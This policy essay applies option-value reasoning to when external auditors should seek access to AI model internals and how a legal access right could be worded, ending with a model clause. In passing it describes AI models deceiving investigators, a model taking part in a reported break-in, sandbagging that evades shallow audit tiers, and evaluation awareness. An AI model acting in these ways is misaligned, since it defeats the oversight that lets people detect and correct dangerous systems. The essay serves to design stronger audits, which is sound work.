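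In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Development is permanent, but an area left alone can still be developed later. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore demand a higher expected benefit before developing it, even if they don't mind taking risks. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

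*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies this to a firm that can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, starting immediately. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $773 in today's money. Waiting is worth $173 more because the firm avoids building a factory whose widgets would sell for only $100.

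The firm gains by waiting only because it can't get its money back. If it could sell the factory after a year for the full $1,600, building now would be worth $827, more than waiting. The gain also depends on the opportunity lasting. If there were more than about a 22% chance that a rival would take the only suitable site during the year, the expected profit from waiting would drop below the $600 from building now, and the firm should build now.

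Spending on early access to model internals is only partly irreversible. Salaries paid to auditors whose tools don't work yet can't be recovered, but secure rooms have other uses and engineers keep their skills. Waiting would also bring useful information, since researchers publish new tests of interpretability methods every few months. The remaining question is whether auditors could still secure access later.

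AI safety advocates argued about whether to make a deal early or wait in October 2025, when some American politicians wanted to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that the commentators Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to accept a ban on state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out worries about frontier models, leaving advocates with less to bargain with each year. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, agreed about the crowding out but thought advocates were strong enough to hold out for better terms.

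Ten months later, the Hugging Face break-in had made frontier safety a leading political issue. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that evaluators had moved from a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry to the centre of the debate in about two months. The opportunity had grown, but nobody had predicted the break-in, and the attention could fade as quickly as it came.

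### A rule for deciding

A simple rule combines these considerations. Build early if

p(VL + hW) > C

where:

- p is the chance that interpretability methods mature
- V is the value of one year of working audits
- L is the lead time in years
- h is the chance that, if auditors wait, someone later refuses them access for good
- W is the further loss in that case
- C is the cost of holding access early

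The rule compares building now with waiting until the methods work. If the methods mature, those who built early get L extra years of working audits, worth VL. They also avoid the risk of a permanent refusal, which is worth another hW. W counts only the audits lost after the first L years, to avoid double counting. If the methods never mature, the early builders have spent C for nothing.

The rule accounts for the value of waiting by excluding audits that would have happened without an early start. It also assumes that the methods need at least L years to mature. If they matured in one year, an early start could gain only one year, however long the lead time.

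This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units: V = 100, L = 3, h = 0.2, W = 500 and C = 60. The extra years of audits are worth VL = 300 and the protection against refusal is worth hW = 100, for a total of 400. The break-even p is 60/400 = 0.15, so building early is worthwhile if the methods have more than a 15% chance of maturing.

The next table shows the break-even p for other lead times and chances of refusal, with everything else unchanged.

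| Lead time | No risk of refusal | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 3 years | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 5 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With these numbers, lead time matters more than the risk of refusal. Removing that risk raises the break-even p only from 0.15 to 0.20, while cutting the lead time from three years to one doubles it to 0.30. Early access can therefore be worthwhile even if access rules don't harden, as long as access takes years to build. This strengthens the case for early access, because the evidence for long lead times is better than the evidence that access rules harden. But W, the loss from a permanent refusal, could be much larger than 500. If it were 2,000, an extra five percentage points of risk would matter as much as another year of lead time.

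Nobody has a well-founded value for p, so it helps to estimate how large V would have to be, in dollars, to justify early access. A six-person team at each of five developers would cost $54 million over three years. If p is 0.15 and there is no risk of refusal, working audits would have to be worth at least $120 million a year to justify that spending. Engineering and release delays would raise that threshold, perhaps several times over. Even so, it seems modest next to the $5 billion or more that OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire.

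### Building in stages

The rule treats access as a single expense, but its parts have different costs and lead times. Suppose that, in the example above, a legal right takes three years, costs 10 and prevents a later refusal, while rooms and staff take one year and cost 50. Starting only the legal work now would cost 10 and gain two years of audits and the protection against refusal, worth 300, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 0.03. Starting the rooms and staff now too would cost another 50 and gain one more year, worth 100, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.50.

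If p were 0.3, following the original rule would mean building everything, but starting with the law alone would do better. The slowest part should come first, and the expensive parts can wait for better evidence if they are quick to build. Training auditors takes about two years, so it should probably start well before work on the secure rooms.

Another reason to hold back is that good evidence may be about to arrive. Suppose an experiment next year will settle whether the methods can mature, and the risk of refusal doesn't grow in the meantime. Waiting for the result loses one year of audits if the methods can mature and saves the full 60 if they can't. In the original example, the option to wait raises the break-even p from 0.15 to 0.375. A single experiment is unlikely to settle the question, because researchers would have to test a method on many models to learn its error rates, so the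 true effect is smaller.

### Uses available now

Some kinds of access are useful today. If the value of these uses is U, early access is worth its cost when p(VL + hW) + U > C. In the original example, a U of 40 lowers the break-even p from 0.15 to 0.05. If U is 60 or more, it covers the cost of early access even if the methods never mature.

Only uses that need the access in question should count towards U. These include further training that recovers hidden abilities and gradient-guided searches for harmful prompts, which both need de facto white-box access. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring by reading code and talking to staff, so those findings should not count.

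Goodfire's work at OpenAI already uses activations themselves. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so the work counts towards U for the public only to the extent that it makes the models safer or Goodfire publishes what it learns.

### Would the effort win more elsewhere?

Auditors have limited influence, and the more of it they use to get access to activations, the less they have left to secure computing power, data, documents or the right to publish. Cen and Alur note that black-box audits use fewer resources, whereas auditors usually have to recalibrate interpretability tools for each new model.

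Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't get access to internals should ask for more data or computing instead. In their lie-detection tests, extra data helped most when the auditor couldn't see any hidden layers, so this trade is most useful to auditors with the least access.

In the rule, C should include the value of the best alternative use of the effort. If that effort could have secured publication rights worth 100, C rises from 60 to 160, and the break-even p rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

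Under an agreement between Anthropic and METR, an experienced evaluator, six METR employees can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can question these in public. The models' architecture is off limits, and because a full set of activations would reveal some of it, METR probably can't explore activations freely. The agreement was still a good one for METR because it mainly studies how agents behave.

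The same agreement is some evidence that auditors don't always have to choose between deeper access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is planning three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get the deepest access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier for now, and Anthropic says it will consider increasing the group's access and freedom to publish at the same time.

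The objection is convincing for current negotiations with companies. An auditor who finds something in the activations but can't publish it has gained little for the public, so publication rights should usually come first. The objection is less convincing for legislation, because listing several kinds of access in a bill takes little more effort than listing one, and because the years of delay make L large.

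Developers' own standards also favour some access requests over others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes using outside assessors at the "times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025)). On that basis, an auditor could easily defend a request to train the model further, but would find it much harder today to defend a request for unlimited access to activations.

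### False comfort

An inspection with weak tools can make people feel safer than they are. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an inspection catches three in ten of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. Out of 100 models, 97 pass, and seven of those are dangerous. Passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%, but people will mainly hear that inspectors found nothing. If the developer then relaxes its other safeguards, the inspection may have done harm.

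Evaluators are frank about how weak their tools are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

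The Hugging Face investigation used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, called the work a "slop-vestigation", and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that flawed tools were filling in for "completely inadequate human time", as TNW reports.

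Small teams also give false comfort. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and the most important problems to be in whatever it doesn't reach. Krell may have an interest in larger audits because his company works in security, but his objection to the team's size is hard to dispute.

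Refusing access to internals wouldn't prevent false comfort, because black-box tests give it too. Access to internals has sometimes made people less confident. For example, Mythos Preview's good behaviour in tests became less reassuring once Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in its activations.

Auditors can also look inside a model without certifying it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI. These measures protect careful readers better than they protect the public, since politicians and journalists may still repeat only the verdict. According to CNBC, President Trump has already praised the AI companies for their "tremendous self-policing". A reassuring report from an outside evaluator would make it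 easier for him to oppose a law.

Early inspections can do more harm than good by giving false reassurance, which would make U negative. If the net harm were 40 units in the original example, the break-even p would rise from 0.15 to 0.25. This risk is a much stronger reason to delay official verdicts based on activations than to delay the access itself.

### Could asking too early backfire?

Demanding access that auditors can't yet justify might provoke a lasting refusal. In the original example, auditors would then lose the 300 from starting early and the 500 from later audits, or 800 in total. If asking early has a 20% chance of provoking such a refusal, the expected gain falls from 400 to 240 and the break-even p rises to 0.25. If the chance is 50%, the expected gain falls to zero, and asking early isn't worthwhile however likely the methods are to mature.

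Opponents take advantage of weak evidence. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers convinced themselves that chimpanzees had learned sign language. The institute is one of the world's main evaluators and wanted the tests to improve, but David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, claimed its criticism showed that evaluations used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Supporters of early access should expect the same treatment if they promise that activations will expose deceptive models and the first inspections find nothing.

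Some of the hostility is about who the evaluators are. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded a lot of AI safety work. Waiting for better methods wouldn't address that complaint, but hiring auditors from a wider range of backgrounds might.

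There is little evidence since 2024 that rejections of mandatory audits last. California rejected them in 2024 and again in 2025, but its new framework requires the state to certify independent verifiers by January 2028, according to TNW. The rejections delayed audits in California but didn't stop Illinois from requiring them.

Companies have also given in, as OpenAI did in November under what ITPro describes as political pressure. But that pressure followed a break-in that everyone could understand. Nobody has yet campaigned for access to activations without an incident or a proven method to cite, and such a campaign would be harder to win.

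## How can an early right be worded so that it does not fix the wrong kind of access?

If access rules are hard to change later, an early right could leave auditors with the wrong kind of access, because legislators would be writing it for tools that may be obsolete within a few years.

Evaluators have not settled what a standard should contain. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it remains unclear what makes an evaluation good, or even what needs evaluating. They are discussing tests of how AI agents behave, and far more people run such tests than read activations.

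Leaving the rules unspecified is also risky. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some experts fear AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems if there are no agreed standards or legislation. Regulators looking for a precedent might then copy the terms of a weak pilot program.

### A right written for one tool

If a law passed in early 2025 had said that auditors "may read the activations of any model on sale", it would have covered few of the methods that auditors might want to use by late 2026, even though the wording would have sounded generous.

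| Method | What the auditor needs | Covered by the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for deception | To read activations | Yes |
| Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested | To change activations while the model runs | No |
| Further training to recover hidden abilities | To change the weights of a copy | No |
| Editing a model's written reasoning | To have the model continue from altered text | No |
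| Assessing a training run | Earlier versions of the model and training records | No |

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as a standard part of AI safety. The assessors would look at intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. But the model most involved in the break-in was internal, so a right limited to models on sale would not have covered it.

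A right to one tool's output would be even narrower. If the law had guaranteed auditors only the output of a developer's sparse autoencoder, Anthropic could have complied fully while auditors missed the signs of grader awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview with its verbaliser.

A law should also specify what auditors may do rather than rely on terms such as "white-box", whose meanings vary. In 2024, Casper and colleagues treated further training as de facto white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues including Casper, classes training on an auditor's own data as grey-box. Even within that paper, the general list of grey-box methods includes viewing some activations, but the access level labelled grey-box does not.

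Specific wording is easy to enforce, which is a big advantage. A regulator can quickly establish whether a company provided activations, while a dispute over "appropriate" access could last for years. A durable right probably needs a short fixed list of minimum access and a way to expand access beyond it.

### Matching what insiders have

Access parity, which Apollo Research proposed in May 2026, lets outsiders' access expand along with that of a company's own evaluators, without anyone rewriting the law. The company may offer an alternative that it can show works equally well.

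Parity gives outsiders little access when a company's own evaluators use little access. A developer that only prompts its models would have to share only prompting, a lighter duty than that of a more careful developer, which would have to share the probes and steering it uses in its tests. A company could also move its interpretability work from the evaluation team to a research team and argue that parity no longer covered it.

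A broader comparison would close the second gap. METR's October proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, compares an outsider with an employee on any team who is "studying similar questions". This comparison still doesn't help where no employee studies the question.

Anthropic has the more ambitious aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. But if the company doesn't know why its model misbehaves, evaluators who match its understanding won't know either. A parity requirement therefore needs a minimum standard that applies whatever the company does internally.

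### Following the state of the art

The EU's code of practice uses another standard that changes over time, the "state of the art", meaning the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. This standard does not depend on how careful any one company is, but people disagree about what it includes.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that state-of-the-art access for outside evaluators included further training and the probabilities of possible next words, but not full access to activations. Four months later, Apollo Research proposed a minimum state-of-the-art standard that included activations. Charnock and colleagues based their judgment largely on the access companies had already given evaluators, while Apollo based its standard on what evaluators needed to deal with evaluation awareness.

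If the standard for access is based on past practice, companies can keep it low by all refusing the same thing. If it is based on research, auditors could demand access for any tool in a recent paper, including tools that did worse in *AuditBench* than chatting with the model.

Apollo suggests that governments specify what access auditors get through guidelines, or through rules for evaluating the AI they buy. A regulator can revise guidelines much faster than a legislature can amend a law, so guidelines are a sensible place for technical detail. AI companies would still lobby over each revision, and a cautious regulator might wait for them to agree.

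### Levels that rise with the risk

Tiered schemes let a law provide for deep access without requiring it in every audit. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which cover information and time as well as the model. Each level includes the access granted at the levels before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, raw reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
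| AL2 | Further training on the auditor's data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, further training towards a goal the auditor defines | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

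Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum the EU's code requires, AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and AL3 more experimental. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a proprietary model, though OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire analyse model internals. Charnock and colleagues expect the levels to need updating. They based the levels on public information, so companies may already give some evaluators more access.

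Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company.

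At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, auditors would make still fewer assumptions and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

A law could require a level of confidence and let auditors work out what access it takes, so the law would not have to change when new methods appear. But nobody yet knows exactly what access would be enough for the highest levels. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", a particular danger if a company can choose the easiest audit that satisfies the law.

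Access levels can also fail if deeper access is triggered only by the results of shallow tests. Suppose a law requires AL3 only after a model shows a step change in capability. A model that deliberately underperforms at AL1 would never trigger the inspection that could expose it. Every audit of a powerful model should therefore include further training, which recovered hidden abilities in the sandbagging games but is not part of AL1. Triggers should also include facts that underperformance can't hide, such as the computing power used to train the model or a serious incident.

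Anthropic assigns evaluators to one of three access tiers based partly on its relationship with them. Reuters reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, yet SecureBio is in the lowest tier. A company may reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before giving it more access, but this would be a bad model for a law because an audit of a severe risk could get the least access.

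### Dates for reopening the question

A legislature that can't agree on access to activations could set a date to reconsider it. Auditors then wouldn't have to wait for a scandal to reopen the question, but this only postpones the dispute. Public attention may have faded by then, and companies will have had time to prepare.

The interval between reviews also adds to the wait. If a regulator reviews access every four years and a method could mature at any time, auditors will wait an average of two years for the next review, then longer while developers build what the method requires. Reviews every two years would cut the average wait for a review to one year.

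The default when a review ends without agreement matters just as much. If the old rules continue, companies gain by stalling, and if the right expires, auditors could lose all access. Setting a date for deeper access to begin automatically would put pressure on companies, but the date might arrive before any method works. It is better to let auditors use a method once there is proof that it works, and to update the other terms through regular reviews.

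### Reporting what nobody could check

Giving auditors a right to disclose gaps in their access keeps weak access from being mistaken for strong access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo calls openness about an evaluation's limits "meta-transparency".

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model working against it. An auditor who has only transcripts might confirm the claim for models that write down their plans, but report that nobody could test it for models that plan silently. The auditor can report this without a mature interpretability method, and readers can see which part of the claim remains unproven.

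This design works only if the claims are worth testing. A developer could say nothing about silent planning, so a regulator should name the risks that the developer's claims must address. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to set their own criteria rather than only check the company's chosen approach.

Evaluators already have ways to report such limits. The template in *Audit Cards* (2025) has fields for the level of access, the resources available (time, computing and money), and the conditions under which the results become obsolete. METR's Hugging Face report puts its statement about redactions on the first page, so readers know from the start whether OpenAI removed anything important.

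The Indian Express reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company might argue that even the existence of a record it refused to share is confidential. The law should therefore let auditors describe the kind of material they were refused without revealing its contents.

Auditors also can't report the absence of records they have never heard of. A developer could give them an inventory of the records and kinds of access that its own staff use. The inventory would also make access parity easier to enforce, because outsiders could see the staff access that theirs is supposed to match.

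### A model clause

A clause for the largest developers could combine these remedies as follows.

1. For each serious risk that the regulator names, developers must state why they believe their models are safe enough. Auditors approved by the regulator may test these claims on released and internal models.
2. In every audit, auditors may read the model's full written reasoning, control the exact text it receives, use versions with fewer safeguards, train a copy further and examine relevant training records.
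3. Auditors may also use any access that the developer's employees have used for similar questions in the past year, unless the developer shows the regulator that an alternative works as well. Developers must give auditors an inventory of this access.
4. Within two years, developers must provide a secure system through which auditors can read and change anything the model computes, without copying its weights. Auditors may try out new methods on it for an agreed period each year.
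5. Auditors may use a method on this system in any audit once the regulator has confirmed its error rates in blind tests on several models. Until then, they may not use it to declare a model safe.
6. Auditors must publish what access they requested, what the developer refused and which claims they could not test. No contract may prevent this.
7. The regulator must review the access in every audit at least every two years, and may add to it at any time.

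The clause covers "anything the model computes" without naming activations or probes. That wording includes activations today and would also include whatever replaces them if developers change how models work.

Suppose that in 2030, white-box tools still fail on new kinds of lies. To check whether a model underperforms on purpose, an auditor trains a copy on correct answers and compares its scores with the original's. The auditor reports another claim, that the model has no hidden long-term goals, as untested. Auditors use the secure system only for trials, and most of its cost that year is wasted, but nobody has declared a model safe because an unreliable tool found nothing.

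Suppose instead that by 2030 a new tool catches 95 of every 100 deceptive models in blind tests and wrongly flags two of every 100 honest ones. Auditors can use it in their next audit without a new law, even at a developer whose own staff have never tried it. The auditors will already have practised on that developer's models. If one model in a hundred is deceptive, only about a third of the flagged models will be deceptive, so a flag should lead to further investigation rather than an immediate ban.

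The regulator's approval of methods is the weakest part of the clause, because companies will dispute the test results. Each approval should cover only one question and lapse if the method starts to fail on newer models.

### What to ask for now

Supporters of access should ask now for the right to test safety claims, the access that applies to every audit, parity with employees, and the right to disclose gaps. None of these requires further progress in interpretability. The same law should also require developers to build a secure system, because they are unlikely to build the part for reading internals unless required to.

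The law can initially leave out lists of approved tools, required error rates, a standard format for activations, certificates in interpretability, and compulsory audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Regulators can add these once there is evidence for them, without amending the law.

Auditors are unlikely to win the whole clause in negotiations with a company, so they should give priority to the right to publish which access they were refused. This right places little burden on the company and makes it harder for anyone to mistake a limited pilot for a full inspection.
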